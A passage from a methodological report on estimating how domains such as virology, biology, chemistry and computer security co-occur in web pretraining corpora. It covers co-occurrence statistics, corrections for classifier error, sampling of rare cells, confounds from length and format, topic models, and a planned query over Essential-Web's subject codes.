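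Reports should therefore give both conditional shares along with the four counts. Here, 90% of virology documents also contain biology, while only 4.5% of biology documents contain virology. The counts show how many documents each share is based on, and readers can use them to calculate other measures.

Phi is still worth adding because it has some record of predicting how features are arranged inside a network. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 documents through the language model Gemma-2-2b and recorded which of about 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features were active in the same 256-token block. They grouped the features by co-occurrence using phi, Jaccard and three similar measures, then compared each grouping with one based on the features' directions. Phi gave the closest match. This supports using phi to predict which directions lie close together,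 but it is not evidence about whether domains have dedicated units.

One of the other measures was simple matching, the share of cases in which two labels agree. It would be useless for virology because almost every document lacks both the virology and biology labels, which counts as agreement. In the example, simple matching gives 98.1%, and it would still give 97.9% if no virology document were on biology.

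### When the labels are wrong

The example so far has assumed perfect labels. Suppose instead that a virology classifier finds 98% of the virology documents (its recall), and that 44% of the documents it flags are on virology (its precision). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures for a keyword list meant to catch text related to biological threats.

The classifier flags 2,227 documents, including 980 of the 1,000 virology documents and 1,247 false alarms. Even if the biology labels are perfect and the classifier misses the same share of virology documents inside and outside biology, the measured overlap with biology depends on how many of the false alarms are about biology.

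| | True counts | All false alarms on biology | No false alarms on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled virology | 1,000 | 2,227 | 2,227 |
| Of these, with biology | 900 | 2,129 | 882 |
| Of these, without biology | 100 | 98 | 1,345 |
| Share with biology | 90% | 96% | 40% |

A keyword list that matches general immunology terms will produce results like those in the third column, and one that matches articles on computer viruses will produce results like those in the fourth. Precision and recall are the same in both cases, so they alone cannot show whether the co-occurrence estimate is too high or too low.

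Precision also changes from one corpus to another, so it has to be measured again on each new one. O'Brien and colleagues measured theirs on a test set in which about 36% of the documents belonged to the target category. In the example, only 0.1% of documents are on virology, so a precision of 44% requires a classifier that wrongly flags only one in 800 of the other documents. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains why false alarms matter more than misses for rare categories. A 2% miss rate lowers the count by 2% however rare the category is, but a fixed false-alarm rate inflates the count by a larger percentage when the category is rarer.

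The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in two steps. The share of documents that a classifier flags equals its recall times the true share, plus its false-alarm rate times the remaining share. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

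In the example, the false-alarm rate is 1,247 out of 999,000, or 0.125%. Subtracting 0.1249% from 0.2227% and dividing by 0.979 gives 0.1%, which is the correct 1,000 documents.

In practice the false-alarm rate has to be estimated from a hand-labelled sample. A sample of 2,000 documents that are not on virology would contain two or three false alarms on average. The corrected count would be about 1,250 if the sample contained two, about 230 if it contained four, and negative if it contained five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when a classifier is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

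Sampling from the flagged documents works much better for a rare domain. If a reader checks 400 of the 2,227 and finds that 44% are about virology, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the flagged set contains an estimated 980 virology documents, give or take about 110. Estimating how many the classifier missed still requires a separate sample of unflagged documents.

The correction also assumes that error rates are the same throughout the corpus, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges of its own use of the method. If they differ, the corrected co-occurrence counts can be badly wrong. Suppose every false alarm is on a biology document, and an analyst applies the overall rates to documents with biology and to those without. The corrected counts are then 2,150 virology documents with biology and −1,150 without. These still add up to the correct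 total of 1,000, so checking only the total would not reveal the error. Analysts should therefore estimate recall and the false-alarm rate separately for each group.

The PPI++ method, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines, avoids the division. It starts with the share found in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it according to the difference between the rates at which the classifier flags documents in the full corpus and in the sample. Some such correction is necessary even with good labels. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) warns that treating the output of a 90% accurate classifier as the truth can produce confidence intervals that miss the true value far too often.

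### The hundred documents without biology

The cell for virology without biology matters most to the theory and is the hardest to estimate. It is the smallest of the four, so even small error rates in the larger cells can greatly distort it. Wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the 979,900 documents on neither subject as virology would nearly double the cell's count.

A random sample of 10,000 documents from the corpus would contain only one of these cases on average, too few to settle the matter. Reading only documents already marked as virology without biology is far more efficient. If no false alarms are on biology, there are 1,345 such documents, and 98 of them are real cases. A reader who checks 300 at random should find about 22 real cases. The 95% confidence interval for the whole group would then be about 66 to 146 real cases, which is wide but clearly excludes zero.

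If the reader found none in 300, the true share could still be as high as 1%, or about 13 documents. Reading a sample can therefore put an upper limit on how common a combination is, but cannot prove that it is missing. In a corpus as large as Essential-Web, 13 documents per million would be about 300,000 pages. Anyone who reports an empty cell should state this upper limit beside the zero.

Some genuine cases will be in other cells because the virology classifier missed them or the biology classifier found biology that wasn't there. The reader should check documents with both labels as well as rejected ones. If the sample deliberately includes more of the likely cases, those documents need lower weights to offset their higher chance of selection.

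A second person should label the same documents without seeing the first person's answers. Raw agreement will be high even when it means little. Suppose each person marks 22 of the 300 documents as genuine, but only 15 of these are the same. They agree on 95% of the sample, but on barely half of the 29 documents that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, is only 0.66.

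Disagreements are more likely when categories are narrow, as with the three-digit subject codes in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*. If the two readers keep disagreeing about whether a brief mention of cells counts as biology, the definition needs to be clearer before anyone counts more documents. Readers also make mistakes, so some of a classifier's apparent errors will be errors in the hand labels.

### Length, format and copies

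Even perfectly labelled domains can co-occur for reasons that have little to do with their subject matter, such as document length. Suppose half the documents in a corpus have one chunk and half have 20, and two unrelated domains each appear in 2% of chunks. Each domain then appears in 2% of the short documents and 33% of the long ones. Among documents of the same length the two domains are uncorrelated, but across the whole corpus their phi is 0.17, because long documents are more likely to contain both.

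Labelling can make this worse because long documents have more chances to be flagged. The keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues used flags any document containing at least two listed terms, and their second-stage classifier flags a document if any chunk scores above a threshold. A classifier that wrongly flags one chunk in a thousand will wrongly flag about 5% of documents with 50 chunks.

Counting in chunks of equal length removes most of the effect, and limiting the number of chunks from each document also helps. Li and colleagues, for example, took at most four 256-token blocks from any one document. If the analysis has to use whole documents, comparing only documents of similar length removes most of the effect.

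Shared format can create a correlation in the same way. Suppose a corpus of a million documents includes 100,000 academic papers. Two domains each appear in 20% of the papers and 1% of everything else, independently in both groups. They share 4,090 documents, but would share only 841 if they were independent across the whole corpus. The lift is 4.9, entirely because both domains are more common in papers than elsewhere. Wettig and colleagues found little overall dependence between topic and format, but that average includes a few strong pairs, so the effect could still be large for two particular domains.

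One can control for format by calculating the number of shared documents expected by chance within each format and adding up the results. In this example, the expected number is 4,000 for papers and 90 for the rest. The total of 4,090 equals the number observed, so the lift falls to 1. WebOrganizer's 24 format labels suit this calculation, and it also works with groups of documents of similar length.

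However, a network trains on the text as it stands, including long documents and academic papers, so the uncontrolled counts describe its training data. The controlled counts help explain why two domains appear together. If the two sets of counts differ greatly, the co-occurrence may change in a corpus with a different mix of formats. If no format contains virology without biology, the whole corpus lacks such text, and controls can't make up for its absence.

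Duplicate documents inflate every count, but they distort small cells the most. If one of the 100 exceptions is a news story that 59 other websites also carry, the cell's count rises to 159. Removing duplicates before counting fixes most of this, although it can miss copies with small edits. If the developer left copies in the training text, a second count that includes them is also useful, because the network was trained on them repeatedly.

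Copies and near-copies also make confidence intervals too narrow, because they are not independent pieces of evidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem in its pairs of review comments, which are not independent when they are about the same scientific paper. It resamples whole papers with replacement 10,000 times and recalculates the result each time. It also varies the classifier's error rates in each resample, so that the interval reflects uncertainty about the labels. The equivalent for web text is to resample whole websites. A hundred exceptions spread over 80 sites would then give a much narrower interval than a hundred from three sites.

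## Estimating correlations with topic models

The statistics in the previous section need labels, so someone has to decide in advance which domains to look for. A topic model works from unlabelled text, finding groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents and estimating how much of each document comes from each group. The correlations between those amounts are a poor substitute for labelled counts when a domain is rare, as virology is, but the topics can help to find subjects that a list of labels has missed.

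In these models, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A topic may match one domain, but it may also cover several or only a small part of one, and some topics capture things like a journal's front matter instead of a subject.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in 2003, is the standard topic model. It treats each document as the result of a random process:

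1. Draw the document's mixture of topics, for example 50% biology, 30% medicine and 20% chemistry.
2. For each word, draw one topic from that mixture.
3. Draw the word itself from that topic's list of probabilities.

If the biology topic gives "cell" a probability of 2% and the other two give it 0.1%, each word in this document has about a 1% chance of being "cell". People don't write this way, and the model ignores word order. To fit the model, software works backward from the actual words, searching for topics and mixtures that make them probable. A researcher then reads each topic's most probable words and gives the topic a name.

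The first step needs a rule for which mixtures are likely before the model has seen any words. LDA uses a Dirichlet distribution for this prior. It has one positive parameter per topic (a_1, a_2 and so on), and a_0 is their sum. Topic i has an average share of a_i ÷ a_0. The covariance of two topics' shares, which is positive if they tend to rise together, is:

covariance of i and j = −a_i a_j ÷ [a_0² (a_0 + 1)]

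All the parameters are positive, so the covariance is negative for every pair of topics. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

correlation of i and j = −√[a_i a_j ÷ ((a_0 − a_i)(a_0 − a_j))]

With 50 equal parameters, the correlation is −1/49, or about −0.02, for every pair of topics, whatever the parameters' size. No choice of parameters can make biology and chemistry positively correlated. With label frequencies in place of average shares, the same formula gives the phi coefficient of two labels that can never appear on the same page. LDA's prior therefore represents correlations no better than a rule that allows only one label per page.

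The words of a long document can outweigh the prior, so the estimated shares of biology and chemistry may still be positively correlated across documents. The prior has more influence on the estimates for short texts, such as 256-token chunks, because they contain fewer words to outweigh it.

### The correlated topic model

*A correlated topic model of Science* (Blei and Lafferty, 2007) changed only the first step. Its model draws a score for each topic from a multivariate normal distribution, which has a covariance for every pair of scores. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. These shares follow a logistic normal distribution. The model learns the covariances from the text, and they can be positive.

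The change makes the model harder to fit, because the mathematical shortcuts that work for the Dirichlet no longer apply. The software alternates between estimating each document's scores and re-estimating the topics and covariances. This guarantees only a local optimum, so a different starting point may give different correlations.

A single entry in the covariance matrix also has no fixed meaning. As Blei and Lafferty note, adding the same number to all of a document's scores leaves its shares unchanged. If that number varied at random from one document to the next, every covariance would rise by the same amount, and the model would fit the text equally well. The variance of the difference between two scores does have a fixed meaning, because the added number cancels out.

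Blei and Lafferty demonstrated the model on 16,351 articles that the journal *Science* published from 1990 to 1999. They removed common words such as "the" and words that occurred fewer than 70 times, and fitted 100 topics to the remaining 5.7 million words. They drew a graph that links two topics only if each helps to predict the other after accounting for all the other topics. Genetics topics formed one cluster, and a reader interested in the brain could use the graph to find the neuroscience topics.

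Two subjects can often appear together and still have no link in such a graph. For example, virology and chemistry could share many articles but would be unlinked if biology accounted for the whole association.

To compare the model with LDA, they used a smaller set of 1,452 articles from 1960. They fitted both models to nine tenths of the articles, measured how probable each model made the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every article had been held out once. The correlated model did better at every number of topics they tried. LDA performed best with about 30 topics, and the correlated model with about 90. In a second test, the models saw a few words of an article and had to predict the rest. The correlated model's uncertainty was roughly 10% lower than LDA's, equivalent to having nearly 200 fewer words to choose from, because a few words on one topic also made related topics more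 likely.

This is good evidence that topics in *Science* are correlated, but weaker evidence of how strongly, because the results are a graph and a measure of fit rather than a table of correlations. The paper's example of genetics co-occurring with disease motivates the model and is not one of its results.

The model is even less suited to finding a missing combination. It gives every document a nonzero share of every topic, so no document is entirely without biology. A normal distribution also gives some probability to every combination of high and low scores, unless the two scores are perfectly correlated. The model therefore assumes range independence. Covariance, like phi, is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two domains is nested in the other.

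### Topic models of pretraining text

Every article in *Science* is about science or its politics. Web text contains far less science, and topic models of web text tend to reflect that.

*The Pile* (2021) describes a training set of 22 sources, each with its own 16-topic LDA model. The topics for the Common Crawl portion include politics, education, sports and entertainment. The leading words of another topic are "health", "medical", "care", "treatment" and "body". Programming, logic, physics and law are largely absent from the topics, but may still be present in the text. With 16 topics, the average topic covers 6% of the text, which is more than the share that Wettig and colleagues found for all of science and technology in lightly cleaned Common Crawl. Fitting each source separately suits a comparison of sources, but it can't show how a topic from one source relates to a topic from another.

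*PIN* (2024) reports a 20-topic LDA model of 100,000 documents from a collection that combines text and images. A topic named "Technology and Quality" makes up 12.5% of the sample, and its leading words are "new", "system", "use", "used" and "quality". These words are so general that we would learn little about any domain from the topic's correlation with another, even if the estimate were precise.

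More recent projects tend to cluster embeddings, which gives each document a single topic. In *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did this for the 591 million documents of SlimPajama, a training set that includes C4 and other Common Crawl text. They made 10,000 clusters, grouped these into 300, and had GPT-4o merge the 300 into 12 topics. Science makes up 5.7% of the text and Health 7.0%. They wanted to find a better training mix. Adding Science text raised a small model's average score on nine tests by 1.4 points more than adding random text did.

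Like WebOrganizer's labels, assigning one topic per document hides co-occurrence. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that content typically spans several labels. When GPT-4o ranked the 12 topics, its first choice matched the topic of the document's cluster 57% of the time, and its top three included that topic 81% of the time. One article on oil producers clearing a surplus was clustered under Finance, but GPT-4o ranked Politics first and Finance second. These rankings hint at a good deal of overlap between topics but don't measure it, because GPT-4o ranked all 12 topics even for documents about only one.

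### An association score based on shared vocabulary

*CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides an association score for any two subjects, which looks much closer to what we need. It uses 15.1 million Chinese web documents and a hierarchy of 403 narrow subjects under 12 broad ones. The system links each document to the three narrow subjects whose descriptions are most similar to it. It also extracts five keywords from the document and assigns each keyword to one of those three subjects.

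Every subject has a long list of keyword weights. A keyword's weight is high if documents on the subject often use it, its meaning is close to the subject's description, and few other subjects use it. The association score is the cosine between two subjects' lists. To calculate it, one multiplies the two weights for each keyword, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The score is 1 if two subjects have the same keywords in the same proportions, and 0 if they have none in common.

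This calculation does not depend on whether two subjects share any documents. Suppose virology has a weight of 3 for "virus" and 4 for "vaccine", and computer security has 3 for "virus" and 4 for "password". Their score is 9 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.36, even if no document in the corpus is about both. The score can also miss real overlap. If every chemistry document were also a biology document, but the system always assigned "enzyme" to biology and "solvent" to chemistry, the two subjects could score 0.

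The score therefore measures shared vocabulary rather than co-occurrence, which suits its purpose of finding related text. Gan and colleagues trained four models on documents about finance, then on a larger set that also covered finance's ten closest neighbours, such as law, real estate and corporate management. All four did better on a finance test with the larger set, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 50.8 to 52.1. Some of the gain may come from having more text.

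The links between documents and subjects, unlike the score, could be used to count co-occurrence, but closely related subjects would seem to co-occur more than they do. Every document has exactly three links, however many subjects it covers, so a page entirely about viruses would also be linked to the two next-closest subjects. Natural science accounts for only 1.8% of the links, so counts for its branches would also be based on a small part of the corpus.

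### When the number of topics changes the correlation

Researchers must choose how many topics a topic model finds, and the choice can determine whether there is any correlation to measure. With 12 topics, biology and chemistry will probably fall into one science topic. With 100, they may be separate and positively correlated. With 1,000, biology may be split between cell signalling, ecology and a dozen others, each weakly correlated with chemistry. *Topic Modeling the Hàn diăn Ancient Classics* (2017), a study of Chinese classical texts, explains that too few topics are general and hard to interpret, while too many include some that fit only a few documents.

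Statistical fit does not settle how many topics to use. On the same 1,452 articles, LDA fit best with about 30 topics and the correlated model with about 90. Peng and colleagues chose 300 topics using a measure of how well separated the clusters were, but reached their final number, 12, by human judgement. Astronomy had a topic called "Space" among the 300 but was part of Science among the 12, so any overlap between astronomy and the other sciences fell within a single topic.

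Extra topics may also be near-duplicates. In *The Pile*, at least eight of the 16 topics for court opinions have "court" as their top word, and most of these also include "plaintiff" or "defendant". A strong correlation between two such topics would only mean that the model had split one subject in two.

An analyst can expose this problem by refitting the model with half and twice as many topics, and from several random starting points. Topics don't correspond from one run to the next, so a reader has to mark the biology topics each time. Adding up their shares gives a total for biology that can be compared between runs. If its correlation with chemistry changes sign or size, the result depends more on the settings than on the text. Adding up shares works when the model has split a domain across several topics, but nothing can recover two domains that it has merged.

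### When a large topic absorbs a rare domain

A topic model will probably merge virology with other subjects. If one document in a thousand is about viruses, a sample of 100,000 has 100 of them, while the average topic in a 20-topic model covers the equivalent of 5,000 documents. Splitting a large subject more finely improves the model's fit much more than giving those 100 documents their own topic. Removing rare words, as Blei and Lafferty did, makes merging more likely, because the specialised terms that distinguish virology are among the first removed.

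Topics can mix different subjects even in biomedical text. One topic for PubMed abstracts in *The Pile* has the leading words "bone", "asthma", "vaccine", "study" and "sperm", and another has "women", "patients", "positive", "hiv" and "cancer". Clustering can also mix subjects, and it can separate related ones. In *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025), GPT-4o summarised 100 documents from each cluster of a web corpus. One cluster covers biology, genetics, astronomy and climate science. Vaccination is in another with minerals and agriculture, and diseases are in a third, so pages about viruses could be in any of the three.

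Some methods almost guarantee that rare domains disappear. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports only the 100 densest clusters in two samples of 50,000 documents, so a small subject with scattered pages would not appear. Peng and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the final 12 topics as equal in size as possible, which forces small subjects into larger ones.

When a topic model absorbs one domain into another domain's topic, the first can easily look nested in the second. If the biology topic has absorbed virology, every virology document will have a high share of "biology", even if it mentions no living thing other than the virus. The cell for virology without biology will then be empty because of how the model grouped the words. If a health topic has absorbed virology instead, the same documents will seem to contain no biology.

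A topic whose leading words come from several subjects may not represent a single domain. A better test is to check which topic is largest in a few hundred documents that a person has labelled as virology. If that topic is also the largest in many documents on other subjects, the model has no separate virology topic, and its correlations can't show how virology co-occurs with other domains.

### Negative correlations from shares that sum to one

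A document's topic shares always add up to 100%, so one share can rise only if others fall. If a page has 200 words on virology and 200 on biology, each topic has a 50% share. Adding 400 words of travel advice lowers both shares to 25%, although the page has as much virology and biology as before.

A document's topic shares sum to one, so across a corpus the covariances between one topic's share and all the others add up to minus that topic's own variance. At least one of them must therefore be negative, even if no subject in the corpus makes any other less likely to appear. The correlated topic model allows some pairs of shares to be positively correlated, but its shares must also sum to one.

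The effect makes most correlations between topics negative, with the strongest between the largest topics. The Dirichlet formula above gives a useful benchmark. Two topics with average shares of 1% each have an expected correlation of −0.01, while two with 20% each have −0.25. If the estimated correlation for the large pair is −0.05, those topics occur together more than the benchmark implies, even though the correlation is negative. For rare domains the effect is small unless both domains also share documents with a large topic whose share varies a lot.

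One remedy is to use the ratio of two topics' shares, which other topics can't affect. Adding travel advice to a page that covers virology and biology equally lowers both shares by the same amount, so their ratio stays at one. But most documents contain almost no virology or biology, and the ratio of two tiny estimates is mostly noise.

For the four cells, it is better to multiply each share by the document's length to get a number of words, and to count a domain as present if it has more than some minimum, such as 50. Adding travel advice to a document then doesn't change which other domains count as present. The analysis still has to control for document length, as it would with any other labels.

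The choice of minimum word count can change the result. Suppose that, of 1,000 documents on virology, 700 have at least 100 words from the biology topic, 200 have between 50 and 99, and 100 have fewer than 50. With a minimum of 50 words, 100 documents count as lacking biology, and with a minimum of 100, 300 do. Some of these will still discuss biology, but in words that the model assigned to the virology topic, so a person has to read them before counting them as exceptions.

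## What is known about virology, biology, chemistry and security

Nobody appears to have published the four-cell counts for any pair of these domains in web text. Published figures give only the sizes of some broad subjects and a few counts for other pairs. Other claims about how these domains co-occur are expectations based on their subject matter.

One real page proves that a combination of domains exists, and such pages are easy to think of for most of these pairs. Finding out how rare a combination is requires a count.

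| Pair | Best description | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Virology, biology | Close to nested if virology means how viruses work, but not if it includes outbreak news | Expectation |
| Virology, medicine | Strongly overlapping, no combination missing | Examples for the combinations, expectation for the strength |
| Biology, chemistry | Overlapping, no combination missing | Examples for the combinations, expectation for the strength |
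| Security with each of the others | Nearly separate, with a few pages on both | Examples for the combinations, expectation for the rarity |

### Published shares and pairs

Computing is the best measured of the subjects. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* reports that, in a sample of 102.6 million pages, 7.6% are classified under computer science or software and about 0.5% under mathematics. If the whole corpus is similar, it contains about 1.8 billion computing pages, an unknown share of which are about computer security. The paper gives no share for biology, chemistry or virology.

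Health makes up a larger share of unfiltered web text than science does, both in Wettig and colleagues' Common Crawl sample and in SlimPajama. The gap is much wider in the Chinese pages that Gan and colleagues studied, where health and medicine account for 8.8% of the links between documents and subjects, about five times the share of natural science. Filtering Wettig and colleagues' sample for educational value made science the larger subject. A page about viruses may therefore be more likely to come from a science lesson, and less likely to come from a health site, in filtered text than in raw text.

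The closest published figure to a cross-tabulation comes from a medical dataset built by Hojel and colleagues. They kept pages with one medical code and a second code in medicine, mathematics or a natural science such as biology or chemistry. After further filters for page type and quality, 235 million pages remained, or 1% of the corpus. We can't tell from this total how many pages combine medicine with biology, because the second code could also be medical, as on a page about surgery and nursing.

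Monson reports only two pairs from FineWeb Atlas's table of shared chunks, and neither is about the four domains. Gan and colleagues list the subjects most closely associated with finance but publish no such list for any other subject. Computing is sixth on the finance list, and neither health nor natural science is in the top ten. Their score compares vocabulary, so even a list for virology would not give the missing counts of shared chunks.

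### Virology and biology

The main reason to expect virology to be nearly nested within biology is that a virus can copy itself only inside a living cell, so it is hard to explain how one works without mentioning cells, genes or immune responses. Most pages that meet the strict definition of virology, which requires such an explanation, should therefore also count as biology.

Even so, the cell for virology without biology isn't empty. A materials scientist may describe the geometry of a virus's protein shell, and an engineer may calculate how long infectious droplets stay in the air of a classroom. A page on disinfectants can explain how alcohol breaks up a virus's outer layer, which involves virology and chemistry but not biology. The share of virology pages like these is unknown. It could be 5% or one in 10,000, and it is the number that matters most for this pair.

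Under the loose definition, exceptions such as a notice of a school closing because of influenza must be common, but nobody has published how common they are.

Library classifications also place viruses within larger fields. The National Library of Medicine's *Microbiology. Immunology* (2026), part of the scheme medical libraries use to arrange books, puts them under microbiology. LibraryThing's *CDD579.0*, a page of an online guide to Dewey numbers, puts them under biology. These placements follow from how the fields are defined, so they are not evidence about web pages.

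### Medicine, health news and COVID-19

Virology should overlap heavily with medicine, because much of what people write about viruses concerns disease. But it isn't nested in medicine, because many viruses infect only bacteria or crops, and a page about one of these need not mention patients. Much of medicine, such as dentistry and the treatment of broken bones, doesn't involve virology either. If virology is nested in anything, it is more likely to be biology under the strict definition, though medicine may well cover more of the virus pages under the loose one.

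COVID-19 complicates both pairs, because many pages that mention it are mainly about lockdowns, elections, travel or the economy. The invented corpus from earlier can show how much this could matter. Of its million documents, 1,000 were on virology, and 900 of those were also on biology. Suppose 3,000 documents on neither subject are replaced by documents about the pandemic, 600 of which contain some biology.

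| | Before | With pandemic pages |
|---|---|---|
| Virology documents | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| With biology | 900 | 1,500 |
| Without biology | 100 | 2,500 |
| Share with biology | 90% | 38% |
| Phi | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The documents on other viruses are the same as before, but a pair that looked nearly nested now looks loosely connected. Phi hardly changes. The effect should be much smaller under the strict definition, which would exclude most of the new documents.

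The number of pandemic pages in the training text depends partly on filtering. Gan and colleagues separated time-sensitive pages from lasting ones, such as tutorials, before scoring them for quality. About 15% of the time-sensitive pages passed, compared with 26% of the others. This supports the earlier guess that quality filters remove a larger share of outbreak news than of lessons on viruses, but only indirectly. The pages were in Chinese and covered all subjects, and the filter was built to favour explanation. Among the health links that survived, 22% came from time-sensitive pages, compared with 56% for the broad subject they call Society. The pages also came from a single crawl in late 2025, when the pandemic was no longer the main news.

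Essential-Web allows a more direct check because it records each page's crawl. About two thirds of its 101 crawls took place before 2020, so their pages cannot be about COVID-19 and show how virology co-occurred with other domains before the pandemic. If the share of virology pages with biology falls sharply in later crawls, the likely cause is the pandemic, and comparing news articles with other page types would help to confirm it. Pages on influenza, measles and HIV can serve as a control. If they contain biology about as often after 2020 as before, the web has gained a large new topic without a change in the older ones.

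### Biology and chemistry

Biology and chemistry overlap in pages on topics such as enzymes, photosynthesis or how a drug works. Each also appears without the other, as in a guide to bird migration or a manual on preventing rust in steel. Any large web corpus almost certainly contains all of these combinations.

The phi of 0.50 between biology and chemistry in the first section came from invented counts, and no published figure confirms or contradicts it. Hobbyist pages about gardening and wildlife probably lower the real correlation, since they discuss living things with little chemistry. Educational filtering would remove some of those pages and keep more of the textbook material that covers both subjects, so the correlation could differ a good deal between raw and filtered text.

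Subject codes can also hide the overlap between biology and chemistry. Current editions of Dewey put biochemistry at 572, a biology number, so a page entirely about enzymes can receive one accurate code and never count as chemistry. A count of pages with both a biology code and a chemistry code would therefore miss many of the pages where the two subjects are hardest to tell apart. LibraryThing gives 572 as anthropology, its meaning in much older editions, and a classifier could have learned either meaning.

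Virology and chemistry appear together mostly on pages about antiviral drugs, vaccines and disinfectants. Many of these pages also cover biology and medicine, so a limit of two subjects per page will understate how often virology and chemistry appear together.

### Computer security and shared words

Computer security should be nearly separate from the other three domains. The few pages that combine it with one of them are easy to find because they are memorable. In 2020, British, American and Canadian agencies warned that hackers were targeting COVID-19 vaccine research. In 2017, malware shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Popular articles about computer viruses sometimes explain biological viruses first, so these articles count as virology even under the strict definition.

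Some web pages cover both security and virology, so the two domains overlap. These pages are presumably a tiny fraction of either domain, but nobody has measured how small.

Shared vocabulary could make the fraction look much larger. Security writers borrowed "virus", "worm", "infection", "host" and "quarantine" from biology and medicine. Chemistry has the same problem to a lesser degree, since programmers add a "salt" to a password before storing it. Suppose the invented corpus, without the pandemic pages, has 5,000 documents on computer security, none about virology or biology. Suppose also that a keyword list finds all 1,000 virology documents but wrongly marks 1,000 of the security documents as virology.

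| | True value | With the keyword list |
|---|---|---|
| Share of virology documents on biology | 90% | 45% |
| Phi, virology and biology | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Share of virology documents on security | 0% | 50% |
| Phi, virology and security | 0.00 | 0.31 |

The keyword list makes virology look more closely tied to computer security than to biology. It also adds 1,000 misclassified documents to the 100 real ones in the cell for virology without biology. The second error is easier to miss, because an analyst who compares only virology and biology won't see the overlap with security that would make them suspect the word "virus".

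Topic models may also group pages about biological and computer viruses under one topic built around "virus" and "infected". The keyword score of Gan and colleagues, which is based on Chinese, carries the same risk because Chinese also uses one word, *bìngdú*, for both kinds of virus.

A classifier based on a language model sees the surrounding text, so it should usually pick the right meaning of "virus", but no published test covers these domains. Whoever reads the chunks marked as virology without biology should therefore also read a few hundred marked as both virology and security. A quicker first step is to search those chunks for words that only one of the two fields uses, such as "firewall" and "ransomware" for security and "antibody" and "genome" for virology. The word "virus" can't be one of them because both fields use it.

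### How far scholarly papers can stand in for web pages

Researchers have mapped the subjects of scholarly literature for decades. Their maps place fields close together when the fields' papers or journals often cite each other or are often cited together. In 2009, Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack compared twenty such maps and kept the links that appeared in at least half of them. The resulting map was a ring. One stretch ran from chemistry through earth sciences, biology, biochemistry and infectious diseases to medicine. Computer science lay between the social sciences and mathematics.

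This is the best outside support for the expectations in the first table. Infectious diseases, the field on the map closest to virology, sits between biochemistry and medicine, and computing is far from all of them. But a short distance on a map can't show whether one domain is nested inside another or only overlaps it, because the distance is the same in both directions. Citations are also a poor measure of content. A paper on viral proteins may cite a chemistry paper for one laboratory method and contain almost no other chemistry.

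Citation databases can give one item several subject categories, which seems closer to what is needed, but Web of Science, one of the largest, assigns its main categories to whole journals rather than individual papers. It lists the *Journal of Virology* only under virology, so every paper in that journal would count as virology without biology, even if much of it is about cells. A library scheme that files viruses under biology makes the opposite mistake, because it would count every text filed there as biology regardless of what the text contains.

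Even perfect labels for academic papers would describe only a small part of the web. Academic writing made up less than a tenth of the text that Wettig and colleagues sorted, even after educational filtering. Papers are still a reasonable stand-in for web text on strictly defined virology, because much of the text that explains how viruses work is probably academic or based on academic work. If almost all virology papers also contained biology, that would be fair evidence that strictly defined virology almost always appears with biology on the web too. Papers could not be used to estimate how often loosely defined virology appears without biology, because they exclude school notices, travel advice and most news.

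Papers represent computing worst of all. Computing pages make up 7.6% of Hojel and colleagues' corpus, and those that are code, reference material or forums make up 4.9%. A database of papers would therefore leave out about two thirds of computing pages. Security is probably similar, since much of its text is software notices, forum threads and documentation.

### Whether Essential-Web's codes can isolate virology

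A three-digit subject code is too broad to identify virology. LibraryThing, which Essential AI's *Essential-Web* recommends for looking up codes, places viruses at 579.2. The three-digit code 579 also covers mushrooms and other fungi and, as a remnant of older editions, taxidermy. Of the 3,142 works that LibraryThing lists under 579, only 277, or about 9%, are at 579.2. These are books, not web pages, but 579 would be a usable label for virology only if viruses made up a much larger share of the web pages under it.

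Viruses also appear in several other places in Dewey. Older editions put them under microbiology at 576, a heading LibraryThing still lists. Many viral diseases are in 616, along with heart disease and diabetes. Libraries spread books on COVID-19 across social services (362), public health (614) and respiratory disease (616), much as the pandemic is spread across subjects on the web.

Computer security has the same problem. Dewey places data security at 005.8, while 005 covers software in general.

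A fourth digit would solve much of this, and some codes in Essential-Web have one. Hojel and colleagues use 005.1 and 005.4 in their own filters to select pages on programming. They don't document whether their classifier ever assigns 579.2 or 005.8, and the named labels on the dataset's page stop at three digits. Four-digit codes may also be less reliable, because agreement with the reference models falls with each added digit, and the paper doesn't report it for four.

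The missing cross-tabulation would take little work to produce. Hojel and colleagues estimate that a query for chemistry pages takes less than 15 minutes to write, and the query for the cross-tabulation is only slightly longer. It also doesn't require the full corpus. On the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, the developers mention smaller random samples drawn from across the crawls. At an average of about 1,000 tokens per page, a sample of 10 billion tokens would contain about 10 million pages. If one page in a thousand is about viruses, the sample would include about 10,000 virology pages.

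The query has four steps:

1. List every code that begins with 005, 576, 579, 614 or 616, with the number of pages for each. This shows whether the sample uses 579.2 and 005.8 at all.
2. Mark each page for each domain if either its primary or its secondary code matches. Virology is 579.2 or 576.6, chemistry is 54, and security is 005.8. Biology is 57, 58 or 59, but without the virus codes, since including them would make virology nested by definition.
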